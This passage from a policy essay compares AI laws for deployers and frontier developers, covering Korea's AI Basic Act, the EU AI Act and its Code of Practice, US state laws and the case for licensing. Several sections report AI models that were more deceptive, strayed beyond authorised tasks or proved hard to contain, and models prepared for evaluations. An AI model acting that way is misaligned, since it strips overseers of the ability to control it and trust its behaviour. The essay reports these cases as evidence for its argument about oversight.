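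An amendment that took effect in July dealt mainly with public procurement and support for people who have difficulty using AI (이데일리, 2026, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*). Legislators introduced nine more bills between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would extend the high-impact class to AI that significantly affects job assignments, work allocation and personnel management for employees and other workers. Another would require companies to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. In November, the strategy committee decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except in defence and security, which the Act does not cover (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

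The grace period ends in January 2027 unless the government extends it. On 8 December 2026, the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked for an extension because the ministry had still not finalised its notice on high-impact duties, according to 김 (2026), in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*. The article also cites a survey in which only 2% of 101 startups had a plan and were preparing to comply. That survey was published in January 2026, so it doesn't show how startups prepared during the grace period.

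The federation's point about the notice is fair, and supporters of the EU's delay made the same point about unfinished standards. But the ministry decides when to finish the notice, so if fines can't begin until it is finished, the ministry can prolong the grace period by leaving it unfinished.

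## Laws on frontier AI developers: disclosure, audits and who decides on release

Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws on hiring, lending or dismissal mostly apply to organisations that use AI for those purposes or sell products for them. The EU and three US states have also passed laws on frontier developers, but none requires a public authority to approve a model before release.

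### Why rules about particular uses miss the developer

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an introduction to the law, describes the Act's risk-based rules as concerning "specific uses of AI". Whether a product must meet Article 14's oversight requirements therefore depends largely on the purpose its provider sells it for. A company that sells an assistant for general office work has not sold a recruitment tool, even if many employers paste CVs into it. But if a bank sets one up to filter job applications, Article 25 can make the bank the provider of a high-risk system. The bank would then be responsible for the design of a system whose model it did not train and cannot inspect.

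This makes some sense for wrongful rejections, because the bank chose the use. It does not work for dangers that are present however a model is used, such as an ability to break into computer networks or a tendency to evade human control, because a recruiter cannot prevent either by reading every CV carefully. The Act calls such dangers "systemic risks" when they are large-scale and specific to the most capable models, and deals with them in a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

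### Agents and the person who reads the output

AI agents cause a different problem because they act through tools such as email and a web browser. Most oversight rules are written for systems whose output a person reads before anything happens. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish between a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action. These are easy to tell apart with the CV-screening tool, where the tool gives a score, the recruiter decides and someone sends the email, but an agent can do all three within seconds.

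Suppose the bank asks an agent to fill a vacancy. The agent finds 200 possible candidates, writes to them, reads their replies, books interviews and turns people down, taking about 30 actions per candidate. A recruiter who spent 20 seconds approving each of the 6,000 actions would need about 33 hours. Following the Spanish agency AESIA's advice to approve every action would use up much of the labour the agent was supposed to save. If the recruiter checks only the final list of interviews, she will not notice if the agent misread some replies and dropped those candidates.

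Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called AI agents an important emerging risk. They can run for long periods, use people's login details, go online and interact with each other, which reduces human oversight. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026), written for the United Nations, calls agentic AI "a governance step change".

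A more practical rule would require approval only for steps that are hard to undo. The bank could let the agent search, read and draft, but require a recruiter to send each rejection. Darapaneni and colleagues call such limits "action control" because they apply when the agent acts. Article 14 leaves room for this approach, since it requires oversight to be proportionate to a system's risks and autonomy. But the approach depends on the agent keeping to its limits. The bank has little means of testing whether a model looks for ways around them, so it has to rely on the developer's tests.

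### What the EU requires of developers

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, providers of models with systemic risk must also test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from attackers.

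The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, just above the EU's threshold but far below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

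Most developers covered by these duties follow the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply. The part of the code on systemic risk is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign this chapter start by identifying the risks a model could pose. For each risk, they define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They then test the model, allow a safety margin for errors in the tests, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, they must reduce it and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

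The company explains its decision in a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office. The report must also identify foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. In most cases the company must involve independent outside evaluators in its tests or justify not doing so.

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of this chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic risk duties. In a statement published with the code, they warned that the 10²⁵ threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years and asked the Commission to update it. If the threshold is too low, a small office would have to divide its attention among many models that are no longer unusually capable.

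### Who inside the company answers for risk

Commitment 8 of the code requires a company to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk. The code also describes an arrangement that would normally satisfy this requirement:

| Responsibility | Who could hold it |
|---|---|
| Oversight of the company's risk management | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership of the risks | The executives who run research and products |
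| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance that the process is adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

Making the head of product own the risks is sensible because that person can change the product. But the head of product also wants to release it, so there is a separate risk officer. Companies must give these people adequate staff, money, information and computing power, so a risk officer who cannot get computing time for a safety test has grounds to complain. Under the code, companies should also have a "healthy risk culture", one sign of which is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

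The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on how responsibilities are allocated because the Commission considers this the area most in need of clarification. It offers a checklist and compares the rules with practice in other safety-critical industries.

A more serious weakness is that Commitment 8 does not entitle any of these people to stop a release. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to halt a CV-screening tool, but a chief risk officer under the code may only monitor and advise. The company is free to overrule the risk officer, although doing so would be awkward because it must tell the AI Office how it decided to proceed.

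### What the AI Office can do

The developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents and information. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance if that information is not enough. A systemic risk investigation may follow an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

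*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies how far this access can go. The European Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can use, including the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing, which the developer could otherwise use to prepare its model for the tests.

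Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

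The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 applies the 3% limit to those breaches too. If the maximum for refusal were lower, a developer with a dangerous model could find it cheaper to refuse an inspection than to fail one.

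The AI Office plans to start with talks rather than fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Christoph compares this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and platforms began to take the law more seriously even though the early proceedings led to no fines in the first year. Christoph fears that if dialogues produce only vague assurances, AI developers will conclude that the office wants to avoid confrontation.

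The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for companies that build on someone else's model. The provider of the CV-screening tool could use that channel to report a model developer that withheld documentation it owed. A rejected applicant has no comparable channel for complaints about the underlying model and would be unlikely to know which model it was.

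### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for the companies the act covers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

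| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
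| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

Under the EU's code of practice, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models badly may not have to report an incident until months after it happens.

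A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could owe the EU up to $600 million in fines, compared with $1 million for a violation in California, which is less than half an hour of its revenue. For such a company, the state fines matter mainly because a public finding that it lied or hid an incident could damage its reputation.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). California and New York rely more on the developer's own account, which whistleblowers or an investigation may contradict.

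A developer can largely meet several of these laws with the same paperwork. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drew on both the EU code and SB 53 for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). This overlap weakens the complaint that every new state law multiplies compliance costs, although different deadlines for reporting incidents still require separate procedures.

### The voluntary accord with the White House

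On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. In December, the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check.

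The accord is voluntary, so companies can leave it without breaking any law. The EU's code is also voluntary, but a developer that stays out of it, as Meta had when Christoph wrote in May, still has the duties in Article 55. It must show the Commission another way of meeting them and can expect more requests for information. The accord does include Meta, and American auditors may start work a year before Illinois requires them. But the companies could drop their promise when it becomes expensive to keep, which is when the public would most need it.

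### Who decided on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it. According to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, published on 28 September, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had been more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

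This is good evidence that a developer can stop a release at a commercial cost to itself. But OpenAI set the standards and judged that the model had failed them. SB 53 would have bound OpenAI to any of those standards that were in its published framework, but it lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company under pressure from a competitor could therefore lower a standard and release the model legally. Under the EU code, which OpenAI has signed, it could not release a model whose risks it had judged unacceptable, but OpenAI would again make that judgement itself.

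The AI Office can disagree, but it may not learn the full reasons until after release. A developer must submit its Model Report by the day of release. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may submit a shorter interim report and take up to 15 more working days to submit the full one. People could have been using a model for three weeks before the office received the complete assessment. The office would usually know something earlier, because developers must notify it when they know they are developing such a model, and it is in regular contact with them.

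The office is like Baum and Laux's recruiter who can hold back rejections but does not have to approve them. If the office does nothing, the release goes ahead. A licence would instead require the developer to wait for approval.

Axios reported on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones that have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

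The report does not establish how many employees have these doubts or what their tests found. But these employees have seen evidence that regulators and the public mostly have not, and their employers treat the danger as real in their replies. It would be odd to leave the decision entirely to companies whose staff disagree about it. The staff surveys under Commitment 8 should alert management to such disagreement, but the code does not require companies to publish the results.

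Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Anthropic objected that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Rules that apply only from release could miss such a model while it writes the company's code and helps to train its successor. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that EU duties can apply to internal use that is essential for a product or service, or that affects people's rights in the EU. It is less clear whether they apply to a model used purely for research, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes research and development before a model goes on the market. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send a state office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

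### The case for requiring a licence

The main argument for public approval is that a developer gains all the revenue from an early release but would bear only a small part of the damage if its model helped someone attack a power grid. Even a cautious company may fear that if it waits, it will lose customers to a less cautious one. A licensing rule that applied to all developers would remove much of that pressure. Governments already require outside review of some products that can do less harm. An outside body must assess many medical devices before sale in the EU, while the developer of a frontier model can decide for itself that the risk is acceptable.

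Critics doubt that regulators have the expertise. The code's chairs wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, with much higher pay for technical experts and faster hiring. Christoph cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An understaffed office that had to approve every model would either delay them all or approve whatever developers submitted. Automatic approval would be worse than having no licence, because developers could then point to official approval, much as the officials Green describes could point to a human reviewer.

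More staff would not fully solve this, since there is no agreement on what tests a model must pass. The EU code leaves each company to define its own levels of risk. A licensing authority would have to set these levels for every company, and might forbid a useful model or approve a dangerous one because the test missed something. This is a strong objection to a detailed licensing system today, but a much weaker one to a rule that forbids release when a developer's own tests show that it cannot control the model.

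Another risk is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The people best qualified to judge a frontier model have often worked for a developer or hope to. Large developers can also afford the expense of a long application more easily than new competitors can, so they may welcome a licence requirement that keeps others out. The EU's rules for outside evaluators address part of this problem by requiring experts to declare their interests and the Commission to consider their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. They do not stop an evaluator from being lenient in the hope of a job later.

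The pace of releases is also a problem for licensing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after shelving its predecessor. By the end of a six-month review, the developer would probably have replaced the model, and the review would also delay safety improvements. A licensing authority could limit the delay by reviewing only models substantially more capable than those already approved.

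The hardest objection to licensing is competition between jurisdictions. California alone could keep a model from its own residents but could not stop a developer from training it elsewhere. If the EU required a licence, companies might delay releasing models there, and a dangerous model released in the United States could still harm Europeans. Colorado's experience suggests that a state acting alone will also face lawsuits and political pressure. Licensing would work best if the countries where developers train their models agreed on it. Such an agreement would be slow to reach, but that is not a reason to leave each country without the power to refuse a release.

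### The case for disclosure and audits

Disclosure and audit laws require less of a regulator than licensing does. An auditor does not need to know how safe a model must be in order to check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, recorded the failures and reported incidents. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies and notice when one lowers its standards. Over several years, incident reports could provide the evidence that a licensing authority would need. Complying with these laws costs less than obtaining a licence, so developers have less reason to leave or sue a state that adopts them.

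They also allow a developer to disclose a serious danger and release the model anyway. A company can easily follow a framework that commits it to little, and an audit would confirm that it had done so. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to report problems for fear of losing the contract. New York City's law on hiring tools shows how little an audit duty can achieve when companies decide whether it covers them and nobody looks for breaches. The frontier laws avoid part of that problem because their coverage depends on revenue and training compute, which are much easier to establish than the weight a recruiter gave to a score.

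A yearly audit can come long after a model's release. An audit in early 2028 could reveal that a company had skipped tests on a model it released the previous spring. By then, millions of people would have used it. The prospect of another audit can deter the company from skipping tests again, but the audit comes too late to prevent harm from the first model. Yearly audits are therefore useful for checking whether Commitment 8's risk officer has the staff and independence the company promised, but poorly suited to deciding whether to release a particular model.

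### The advice on human agency

On 16 November 2026, four months after the EU postponed its high-risk rules, two bodies that advise the Commission published a joint statement. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors argue that traditional guard rails are no longer sufficient and that the EU should not compromise its existing laws.

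The advisers would let lower-risk applications progress faster but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. By that standard, the bank's agent could draft emails under light supervision but would need much stricter controls before it rejected anyone. Similarly, a model that people can download should be tested more before release than one that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies if it later needs to switch the model off.

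DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary by an institute concerned with human dignity and technology, asks whose agency the advisers mean. The advisers' statement partly answers this by saying that Europe must be able to evaluate and govern AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it. On this view, human agency requires public institutions that can judge a model for themselves, as well as a recruiter who can overrule a score. The advice does not bind the Commission, and it calls for a careful pace without saying who should decide that a model is ready.

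The Commission could follow much of this advice without creating a licence. If developers had to submit the full Model Report three weeks before release, the AI Office would have time to read it, ask for access and, if the developer appeared to have broken the Act, use its urgent powers before the model came out. Developers would lose three weeks on each major release, and the office would need enough experts to use that time.
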